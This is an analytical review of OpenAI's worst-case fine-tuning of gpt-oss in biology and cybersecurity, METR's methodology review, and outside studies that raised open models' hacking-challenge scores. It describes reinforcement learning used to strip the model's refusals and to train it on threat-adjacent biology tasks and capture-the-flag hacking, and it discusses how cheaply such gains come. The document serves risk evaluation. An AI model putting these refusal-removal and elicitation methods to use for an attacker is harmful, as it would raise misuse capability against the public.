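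The attacker's assumed seven-figure budget is large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could pay for that much computing, so he probably lacks expertise more than chips.

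OpenAI simulated this attacker with its most effective internal RL techniques and the software it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match these tools, but outsiders could have better data and would certainly have more time.

The High threshold is about novices, though, and someone who can run a million-dollar training project is already skilled at machine learning. The threshold could still be relevant if a skilled group trained the model and put it online for less skilled people to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already released "uncensored" versions of several open models, with the refusals removed. They also point out that training a model for ordinary science could unintentionally raise its dangerous abilities. METR, which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases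 the weights for others to build on. METR's review did not cover an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker, because OpenAI did not ask it to.

### How they trained it

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers first reversed this with RL, rewarding the model whenever it complied with an unsafe prompt. After mild adjustments to the training settings, this produced a helpful-only model that refused almost nothing and scored about as well as before on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI says it made the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent in the same way.

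They then ran more RL, this time on biology tasks and with a web browser. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, looking things up and reading what it found. It already knew how to browse, but OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raised biology scores substantially, so the researchers gave it more practice. The training data was of five kinds:

- Public question sets in biology and chemistry.
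- In-house question sets, including one on tacit knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.
- Laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find.
- Web research tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product.
- The unsafe prompts used to remove refusals.

The protocols were included because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts in debugging. Wallace and colleagues think that assembling some of the in-house data took more expertise than a novice would have, and that this helps them estimate the upper limit of what a novice could gain.

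Parts of this training were close to task-specific fine-tuning. Two of the tests involve finding errors in protocols, and Gryphon Scientific also helped write the test of tacit knowledge. Taylor and colleagues later recommended such training, though it can improve a model's performance on the test more than its underlying skill.

### The four tests

OpenAI's own biology tests had these human baselines:

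- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A language model marks the answers against a detailed rubric. Human experts score about 20%.
- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that people learn at the bench or from colleagues. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%. Taking the experts' most popular answer to each question gives 80%.
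- ProtocolQA describes a published protocol with a serious error in it and the failed result, and asks for a fix. There are 108 questions. Among 19 scientists with doctorates, the median score was 42%. OpenAI also uses a higher baseline of 54%, which Wallace and colleagues call the 80th percentile and the model card calls the experts' consensus.
- TroubleshootingBench was new. It uses 52 protocols that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile was 36.4%.

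Only the Gryphon questions cause many refusals. The others are about laboratory problems that could come up in legitimate research, and OpenAI uses them as stand-ins for the dangerous work.

A model with a browser can look up the answers to a published test. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them, used a classifier to flag cheating in the browsing records, and had people check every flagged case. It describes these checks for ProtocolQA and a virology test.

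### What raised the scores

The table gives approximate scores, in per cent, from Wallace and colleagues' charts. Each version of gpt-oss builds on the one to its left. The last column shows a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing.

| Test | Original | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
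| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |

On the Gryphon questions, the score rose from 0 to 71.5, and 62.5 of those points came from stopping the model's refusals. Browsing added 4.4 points and the biology training 4.6. The original model already had the knowledge to score three times as high as the experts on this test, but it scored 0 because it refused to answer.

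On Tacit Knowledge the total gain was 7.7 points, and browsing accounts for all but a sliver of it. The biology training added 0.3.

Scores on the two debugging tests hardly changed. The ProtocolQA score rose by 1.7 points overall, or about two questions out of 108, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. It fell by four points when they removed the model's refusals, then recovered after they added browsing and biology training. Taylor and colleagues saw similar falls, but this one could be due to chance, since some of the confidence intervals in OpenAI's study are several points wide. After training, the model was still about 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA and 26 below the higher baseline. On TroubleshootingBench it was about 11 points below the 80th percentile.

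Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser. The scores don't separate the benefit of having the browser from that of extra practice with it. Either way, an attacker with much less money than the one OpenAI imagined could get most of the improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and anyone can connect an open model to a search tool. On these tests, the expensive part of the attack added between 0.3 and 4.6 points.

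The extra training may have added so little because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive RL on many subjects, leaving little more to bring out. This is why Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic gains. The extra data may also have been too limited, and they concede that the dataset was fairly small and did not cover every skill. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, mediocre examples had held models back. OpenAI's result on protocol debugging is compatible with both explanations.

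### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from new biotechnology. SecureBio had four tests of its own. They covered the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and "World-class Biology", a set of 70 questions that only a small number of experts could answer. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. These are the approximate scores, again from the charts of Wallace and colleagues, on the three tests other than virology:

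| Test | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular biology | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| World-class Biology | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 | 54.8 |

Browsing raised scores on two of these tests by more than five points. The biology training changed the scores by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7, so it had no visible benefit on questions that OpenAI had not written. On OpenAI's own four tests, every change from the biology training was an increase, though most were tiny. The training data may have resembled OpenAI's tests and made the model slightly better at them, or nearly all of these changes may be noise. Neither explanation suggests that the training improved gpt-oss's general ability in biology.

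The comparison with DeepSeek is rough because OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to run on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI says this set-up introduced some uncertainty.

SecureBio also tested the models on longer design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people probe them by hand. It found the tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in reliability and depth, although gpt-oss and o3 were level on the quiz averages. Short questions with fixed answers may have hidden a difference that showed up in longer work.

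These comparisons date from mid-2025. SecureBio has since run the same four tests on an unreleased version of a newer OpenAI model, which scored higher on virology than any other model SecureBio had tested. Refusals still complicate the scores, because two other recent models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in the pathogen and molecular biology sets but did better than the new model on the questions they answered.

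### Voting, and thinning out the biology data

Wallace and colleagues also tried to raise the score on Tacit Knowledge without more training. They had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. This method, called consensus, made no difference to the score.

Voting helps only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gets a two-option question right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 votes will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 25%. A set with equal numbers of both kinds of question would show no overall change. Voting would also change nothing if the model gave the same answer every time. The flat result means that voting doesn't help on this test, but it doesn't rule out other ways of using repeated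 attempts, such as having an expert pick the best one.

They then looked at whether OpenAI had made gpt-oss safer by restricting its original training data. OpenAI had filtered out harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and had roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well as gpt-oss on general science and mathematics. If the halving had weakened gpt-oss in biology, o4-mini should have done better there. But after the same anti-refusal training, both models' biology scores were in line with their general ability.

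Wallace and colleagues conclude that limiting the data did not easily improve safety, and that an attacker might not gain quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second inference seems weaker to me than the first suggests, because halving a dataset leaves at least some of every topic in place, while a filter can remove a topic almost entirely.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents might raise scores further, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' results in *Deep Ignorance* also suggest this.

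### From the scores to the release

The first of OpenAI's two arguments that gpt-oss was biologically safe enough to release is that even the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High capability. The one possible exception is the Tacit Knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss scored a point higher than o3 on it, but their charts and the model card both show o3 slightly ahead.

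This is less reassuring if o3 was close to the threshold, and METR says it was. METR reports that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, where the tuned gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3. That gap is probably the best single piece of evidence for the conclusion.

A weakness of this comparison is that the public cannot use the helpful-only o3. Wallace and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the released o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces. If the released o3's safeguards work well, an attacker would get much less from it, and an open model with no refusals could be more useful despite its lower scores.

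The second part of the case is that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. The tuned model was generally the strongest of the open models, but on the Gryphon questions it was within the margin of error of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on Tacit Knowledge it was level with Kimi K2. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. (OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models, so their own worst cases could be higher.)

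Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this second argument alone. Ten releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the level of open models by 30 points, though no single release would look important. So they say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. In the original abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, they instead say the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. The final risk judgement also depended on threat models and safeguards, and was outside the paper's intended scope.

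OpenAI lists several reasons its training may not have brought out the model's full capability. The training set was small and the tools were simple, and OpenAI suggests that a scaffold that tracks progress and hands parts of the work to other agents might do better. It reports trying supervised fine-tuning only for hacking, so the biology result mostly reflects RL. It also mentions that models can differ in ways no test score would reflect, such as how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

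Within those limits, the study supports the claim that a well-funded team with excellent RL skills, using the data and tools of mid-2025, could not bring gpt-oss up to expert level at debugging laboratory protocols. If novices need that skill and can't get it elsewhere, the model's shortfall is a real obstacle to misuse. The study included no laboratory trial with novices, so it doesn't measure how large that obstacle is.

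### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has published research on AI agents and hacking, to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and an hour to question the authors. The draft contained results for o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the malicious training. The review took place early enough for the reviewers' advice to affect the experiments on gpt-oss.

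METR published its account in October 2025. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions after this review, but it did delete one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared OpenAI's criteria for risk thresholds in the draft with those in the published paper. OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential.

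OpenAI also would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, either improved the elicitation or added tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This ruled out a months-long laboratory trial, for example. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. They had the following results:

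- OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models on it again.
- It added the protocols with deliberate errors, to make the training more like ProtocolQA.
- It published a chart of how scores changed with more computing at test time, though for biology it covered only the voting experiment.
- It spelled out the assumed attacker's skills, data and budget.
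- It reported scores for the model with refusals removed, so that readers could tell refusal from inability.
- It only partly answered the request for clear criteria for High capability.

So the review improved the study. For instance, without the scores for the anti-refusal version, nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out that most of the increase on the Gryphon questions came from the model no longer refusing to answer.

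According to METR, OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, and the partly answered request for criteria probably explains the difference. Across all reviewers, OpenAI reports receiving 22 recommendations and acting on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. These totals seem inconsistent with METR's. If the 22 include all 17 of METR's, six of which were marked urgent, that leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or labelled some differently.

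OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations but doesn't say who made them. One was to let the model make several attempts on every test and choose the best. OpenAI had already done this in part and expected little gain from doing more. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

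The third was to work out how much open models could help where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models refuse almost none of its test questions except Gryphon's, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a reasonable answer about the tests, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss would help someone whose requests every closed model refuses.

### The unpublished thresholds for "High"

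METR asked which scores would make a model High, and why. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it carried out, and says it clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR disagrees, saying OpenAI has published neither clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat, nor a justification for them. Wallace and colleagues describe the decision on whether a model is High as a holistic process that draws on test results, threat models and safeguards.

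METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them in advance. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, or how it had chosen or registered them.

The model card gives the experts' 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", but it does not give a rule for combining the four tests. The tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts on the Gryphon questions and below them on both debugging tests. On Tacit Knowledge it scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the consensus (80%). It therefore passed either one or two of the four tests, depending on the baseline. If High required beating experts on all four, gpt-oss was well short of it. If two were enough, it would have reached High using the 80th-percentile baseline but not using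 the consensus.

Outsiders can therefore use the published scores to check the claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that gpt-oss was below High. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing, so as a compromise it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

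## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained another copy of gpt-oss-120b in hacking, assuming the same attacker. That attacker fits hacking better than biology, because the High threshold in biology is about novices, while OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations. The comparison with o3 was also less sensitive than in biology, because OpenAI had judged even its best released models to be well below High in cybersecurity.

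### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle solved by submitting a secret string, the flag. The organisers hide the flag where only a successful attack can reach it, such as on a machine running faulty web software or inside a badly encrypted message. OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, and its in-house expert sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. All the collegiate and professional challenges require chaining at least two attack steps.

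According to OpenAI's model card, the model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools and had 16 runs at each challenge. The reported score is pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge in only one of its 16 runs, a random 12 of them will include the success 75% of the time.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. OpenAI used five, all simpler than real company networks, and rated four of them easy and one medium. In one of the easy ranges, the model must get a poorly written web server to reveal the credentials for a cloud account, then use them to change a network rule that blocks it. The medium range simulates an online shop, where the model must exploit several flaws and move between machines.

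OpenAI had no human scores for the capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) or the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs, so they treated a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own. A good result would not have been enough for a High capability rating.

### Training on the easier challenges

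Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model was thus fine-tuned specifically for CTFs, but not for the cyber ranges.

OpenAI used Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, to decide when to stop training. A model that trains too long on the same tasks can keep improving on those while getting worse at new ones, and its score on a separate set shows when this begins. OpenAI first removed a few Cybench challenges that were also in its other sets.

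The training was mostly reinforcement learning. In each attempt, the model alternated between reasoning and running commands, and could browse the web. People who solve CTFs often publish their solutions, so Wallace and colleagues had o3 search a few times for every site that held solutions or source code for the challenges, then blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or the name of the challenge, except for a few challenges whose names were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

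The block may have made the browser less helpful in the test than it would be in practice, because a site that hosts solutions can also host tools and documentation that a real attacker would use. The block also couldn't remove anything the model had learned in its original training. If gpt-oss had memorised some published solutions, its scores would overstate its ability, which would strengthen a conclusion that its ability was low.

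### Almost no improvement

On the professional challenges, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI puts the remaining gap between the trained model and o3 at only three percentage points.

The uncertainty is a little larger than the charts show. Wallace and colleagues label their intervals 95% but calculate them from the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 90% intervals. They also resample only the repeated runs at each challenge, so the intervals leave out the chance involved in which challenges were included. A small gain could easily come from chance in the runs or in the selection of challenges.

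Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. The two published accounts disagree about the results with hints, which gave the model a rough plan of the attack. The paper says that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", while the model card says that no model solved any range even with them. The two accounts report tests of slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which might explain the disagreement.

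A score of 0% also does not rule out rare successes. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each range. A model that could complete one range 5% of the time would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, but it would still fail all 30 trials about a fifth of the time. A 5% success rate on all five ranges is much less likely, because the model would then almost certainly have succeeded at least once in the 150 trials.

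### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests. According to an AI classifier that reviewed the attempts, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of them and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues describe had little to do with hacking itself. The model wasted time on commands that took too long, misread the time limits on its tools, and formatted commands incorrectly. It dropped promising approaches early and sometimes guessed the flag. The researchers say they weren't surprised that more practice at CTFs didn't fix these faults, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in working as an agent.

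That explanation is plausible, but METR's guidance on elicitation lists very similar mistakes among the "spurious" failures that a small amount of extra training might fix. OpenAI did a good deal of training and the mistakes remained. Either they are harder to fix than METR guessed, or rewarding the model for finding the flag is a poor way to correct them.

### Imitation, choosing between steps and trying again

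OpenAI tried three other approaches, and reports that none of them added more than four percentage points or would bring gpt-oss up to o3.

The team first tried supervised fine-tuning. They ran a stronger internal model, a precursor to o3, on the high-school and uncategorised challenges and trained gpt-oss to imitate the successful attempts. A model can have trouble learning from text that is unlike its own writing, so they also tried having gpt-oss reword the examples before training on them. Neither version helped. The examples covered only challenges that the internal model could already solve, and none came from the collegiate or professional sets.

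After outside review, OpenAI also had the model propose several possible next commands at each step and choose the best one. This produced only minor gains. The model was judging its own proposals, so having more of them would not help much if it could not recognise a promising approach.

The third approach was to let the model attempt each challenge many more times.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

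Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They fitted this formula to the scores they had:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

$k$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, and $\alpha$ adjusts for similarity between attempts. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means a model that has failed once will probably fail again in the same way, so each further attempt adds less.

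A hypothetical model with a 10% chance of success on its first attempt would reach 75% after 14 attempts if they were independent, but would need about 174 if $\alpha$ were 0.5. The fitted curve for gpt-oss reached 75% at 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and it is a long extrapolation if it rests on the 16 runs per challenge that OpenAI describes. The formula also depends on the score eventually approaching 100%. If the model cannot solve some challenges at all, the real curve will level off below 100%, and the model may never reach 75%, however many attempts it gets.

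The target is also unclear. The text gives 75%, but the chart's caption refers to 50% as the level of a human professional. By the formula, with $\alpha$ no higher than 1, a model that needs 367 attempts to reach 75% would need at most 184 to reach 50%, so an attacker content with solving half the challenges would have a much easier job.

The difficulty of making 367 attempts depends on where the attacker makes them. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can run all of them on private copies. If each attempt cost $10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $3,670 per target, which is trivial for an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Wallace and colleagues accept that well-resourced attackers might do this.

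Someone breaking into a live network risks being noticed with each attempt. If that risk were 1% per attempt (another invented figure), the chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed would be about 2.5%. The estimate is therefore reassuring about stealthy attacks on live systems, but much less so about the search for new software flaws.

### A limit of the model or of the training?

The results could mean that gpt-oss had little more ability to bring out, or that OpenAI's training was not good enough to bring it out.

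The best evidence for a limit in the model is that reinforcement learning, imitation and choosing between steps all helped little, even though they have different weaknesses.

But all these methods were limited by the small set of challenges used for training. Wallace and colleagues say that the set covered cryptography well but contained no real zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Many of the 264 challenges may also have taught the model very little, because reinforcement learning gains almost nothing from a challenge that the model always solves or always fails. The model already did well on high-school challenges, and OpenAI considers them too easy to be an informative test.

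The scaffold was simple as well, with little more than a terminal and a browser. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance. Gpt-oss made the kind of mistakes that ordinary software can address without changing the model's weights, for example by stopping a command that runs too long or keeping a list of approaches the model abandoned too early. OpenAI's best-of-several method did not address those problems directly. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) counts five of its seven recommendations on elicitation as implemented, but the data and the scaffold remained limited.

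The CTF results are fairly good evidence that the limit is in the model, because the training tasks resembled the test. The range results are weaker evidence, because training on puzzles with a single flag may not teach a model to run a long operation, and OpenAI did not report training it on ranges directly. The experiment did not test what an attacker could do with a few dozen practice networks and a better scaffold.

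One useful check would be to train copies of the model on 66, 132 and 264 challenges and compare their scores on the professional set. If the scores rose with the amount of data, the training set is probably limiting the model's performance. If they stayed flat, more challenges of the same kind probably wouldn't help, although a different kind might.

OpenAI's later products show that specialised training in hacking can raise scores, at least for stronger models. BestHub's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a difficult security benchmark, against 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, which could not have helped gpt-oss. The difference on CyberGym was smaller, at 85.6% against 81.8%.

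Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was trained to find zero-days and combine them into working attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* credits this training for a better score than the base model on one benchmark, but reports a worse score on another, which it attributes to shorter and less detailed vulnerability reports. These models make it unwise to treat the gpt-oss result as a general rule about fine-tuning for hacking, but they do not show that OpenAI missed something in 2025, because they started from a much higher level than gpt-oss.

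### How far models have moved since

The comparison with o3 is now badly out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described that model as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised the card, says the model was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, including the cyber ranges.

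GPT-5.3-Codex passed those ranges, but in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of long operations. It scored 86% on the evaluation's short network-security tasks. Models have advanced since then. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* placed GPT-5.6-Cyber at High and cited an Axios report that another OpenAI model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High, during safety testing.

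The downloaded copies of gpt-oss have not changed, but attackers can now train them on better examples. In 2025, the best available examples came from a precursor to o3. Someone repeating the experiment today could train on successful attempts by a model that routinely solves professional challenges, or have a newer model write the scaffold. The 2025 result doesn't show how much either would help.

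OpenAI has nevertheless applied the result to later releases. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. OpenAI trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates also applied to them. That is a reasonable argument about what the new training added, but it does not account for improvements in the methods available to attackers.

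## Fine-tuning tests by researchers and governments outside the developer

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own internal software to simulate an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Outside researchers have much less money, but they can download an open-weight model and train it however they like. Several groups have trained such models on hacking exercises, and the models' scores rose far more than they did in OpenAI's tests. The evidence from biology is more limited. Outsiders can fine-tune closed models only in the ways the developer allows.

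### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much poorer attacker, who has an open model and less than $36 of rented computing time, equivalent to eight hours on one H100 chip. The attacker can't consult a stronger model or read published solutions, and the only feedback is whether they have found the exercise's flag. Wei and colleagues ruled out other help because it would make it hard to tell whether the danger came from the model or from the help.

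They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. After dropping ten broken challenges, they kept 36 for the test and left the other 54 for the attacker to practise on. With a basic scaffold, the model solved 58% of the test challenges on a single attempt. They then tried five ways of raising that score:

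- Giving the model more attempts at each challenge.
- Allowing more rounds of commands within an attempt.
- Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure.
- Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts.
- Having the model redesign its scaffold.

The best of these raised the score by more than 40%. If that is a proportional gain, as the wording suggests, the model went from 58% to at least 81%. The method revised the instructions and involved no fine-tuning. Some of the gain came from trying more often, because the baseline allowed a single attempt, while this method allowed up to 15 revisions and counted a challenge as solved after one success. Revising the instructions still did better than simply repeating the attempt.

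The gain from fine-tuning was smaller but in some ways more surprising. The model went through the practice challenges once, and the team trained it on the 33 attempts that succeeded. It then did better than the original model on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt at each or several. It had produced all the training examples itself without help, so by Li and Liu's test the training was bringing out an existing ability. With longer training, the model's answers became more alike, and it solved fewer challenges when given many attempts at each.

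Collecting the examples, training and testing took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for at most three attempts at each challenge. Whether fine-tuning is a good use of the budget depends on the target. Wei and colleagues found that if the attacker has a private copy of the target to work on, a small budget is better spent on attempts. If the target is a login page that locks the account after a few failures, the attacker has to make the model as reliable as possible beforehand, and fine-tuning is one of the few ways to do that.

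The test has only 36 challenges, so each is worth almost three percentage points. As in OpenAI's study, the confidence intervals don't account for how much the score could have differed with another set of challenges.

### Training on examples from larger models

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, dropped the restriction on outside help. The researchers, who work at Monash University and Amazon, wanted to build better security agents and so set no danger threshold, but they did use task-specific fine-tuning. They assembled 658 hacking challenges, had two larger open models attempt them, and trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 486 of the successful attempts. They removed three challenges that also appeared in the tests.

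The table gives the percentage of challenges solved on a single attempt, before and after training. The last two rows show models without this training, for comparison.

| Model | InterCode (high school) | NYU CTF (university) | Cybench (professional) | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
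| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

The largest Qwen3 gained 9.9 points overall. Its score on Cybench more than tripled, but Cybench has only 40 challenges, so it solved only about five more. Overall, the trained Qwen3 finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models that supplied its training examples, though DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better at the professional challenges. None of the trained models matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from early 2025.

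Zhuo and colleagues also trained copies on different numbers of examples, a check that would have helped with OpenAI's result. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose almost in a straight line from no examples to 486. At 486, the number of examples was still limiting the score.

This linear trend can't continue for long, however. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), an earlier project led by Zhuo, trained the same model on 9,464 examples, nearly twenty times as many, and it scored 33.4%, only 1.5 points higher. Those examples were simulated from published solutions without running the challenges, so each may have been less useful for training than a real success. Alternatively, the model may have been approaching its limit. The two scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

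Papers from 2026 have added less than their number suggests. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage raised scores by 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of threat intelligence, the analysis of attackers and their methods, but lowered the score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4 points. These are mostly tasks for defenders, and a model could improve at them without getting better at breaking into systems. Li, W and colleagues (2026) claim in *Feyospace-v1* that an independent team of seven trained open-weight models to a leading level of hacking ability, which would be important if outside testers confirmed it.

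### Why OpenAI found so little

Some of the difference comes from the models' earlier training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and Zhuo and colleagues say that open models generally lack such training. A model that hasn't learned to persist at command-line tasks can gain a lot from a few hundred good examples. But Qwen3-32B gained nearly twice as much as the two smaller versions, so weaker models don't always gain more.

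The examples also came from a model with a larger lead over the one being trained. DeepSeek-V3 solved about 8 percentage points more of the challenges than Qwen3-32B did before training. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model, it used examples from a precursor to o3. Even o3 was not far ahead of gpt-oss on the professional challenges, so gpt-oss had little to gain from copying the precursor.

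Easier tests also explain part of it. Wei and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on high-school challenges, which OpenAI considered too easy to be informative. About half of the additional challenges that Qwen3-32B solved after training (roughly 16 of 32) were also at high-school level, but the rest came from university and professional competitions.

The scoring also differed. Zhuo and colleagues reported success on a single attempt, while OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Suppose a model solves a challenge 20% of the time and training raises this to 60%. The single-attempt score would rise by 40 points, but OpenAI's measure would rise by only 7, because even before training the model had a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

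The effect is reversed for challenges that a model almost never solves. An improvement from 1% to 5% adds 4 points to the single-attempt score and about 35 points to the 12-attempt score. OpenAI's measure could therefore have missed a model becoming more reliable at challenges it could already solve, but it should have detected new challenges becoming solvable. Its flat result is fairly good evidence that few became solvable.

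The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least 27,000 times as much as the one with $36, so money does not explain the difference, at least not in the obvious direction. The two groups were also asking different questions. Wei and colleagues wanted to know how far a cheap modification could raise a model above its own earlier score, while OpenAI wanted to know whether an expensive one could bring gpt-oss up to o3's level.

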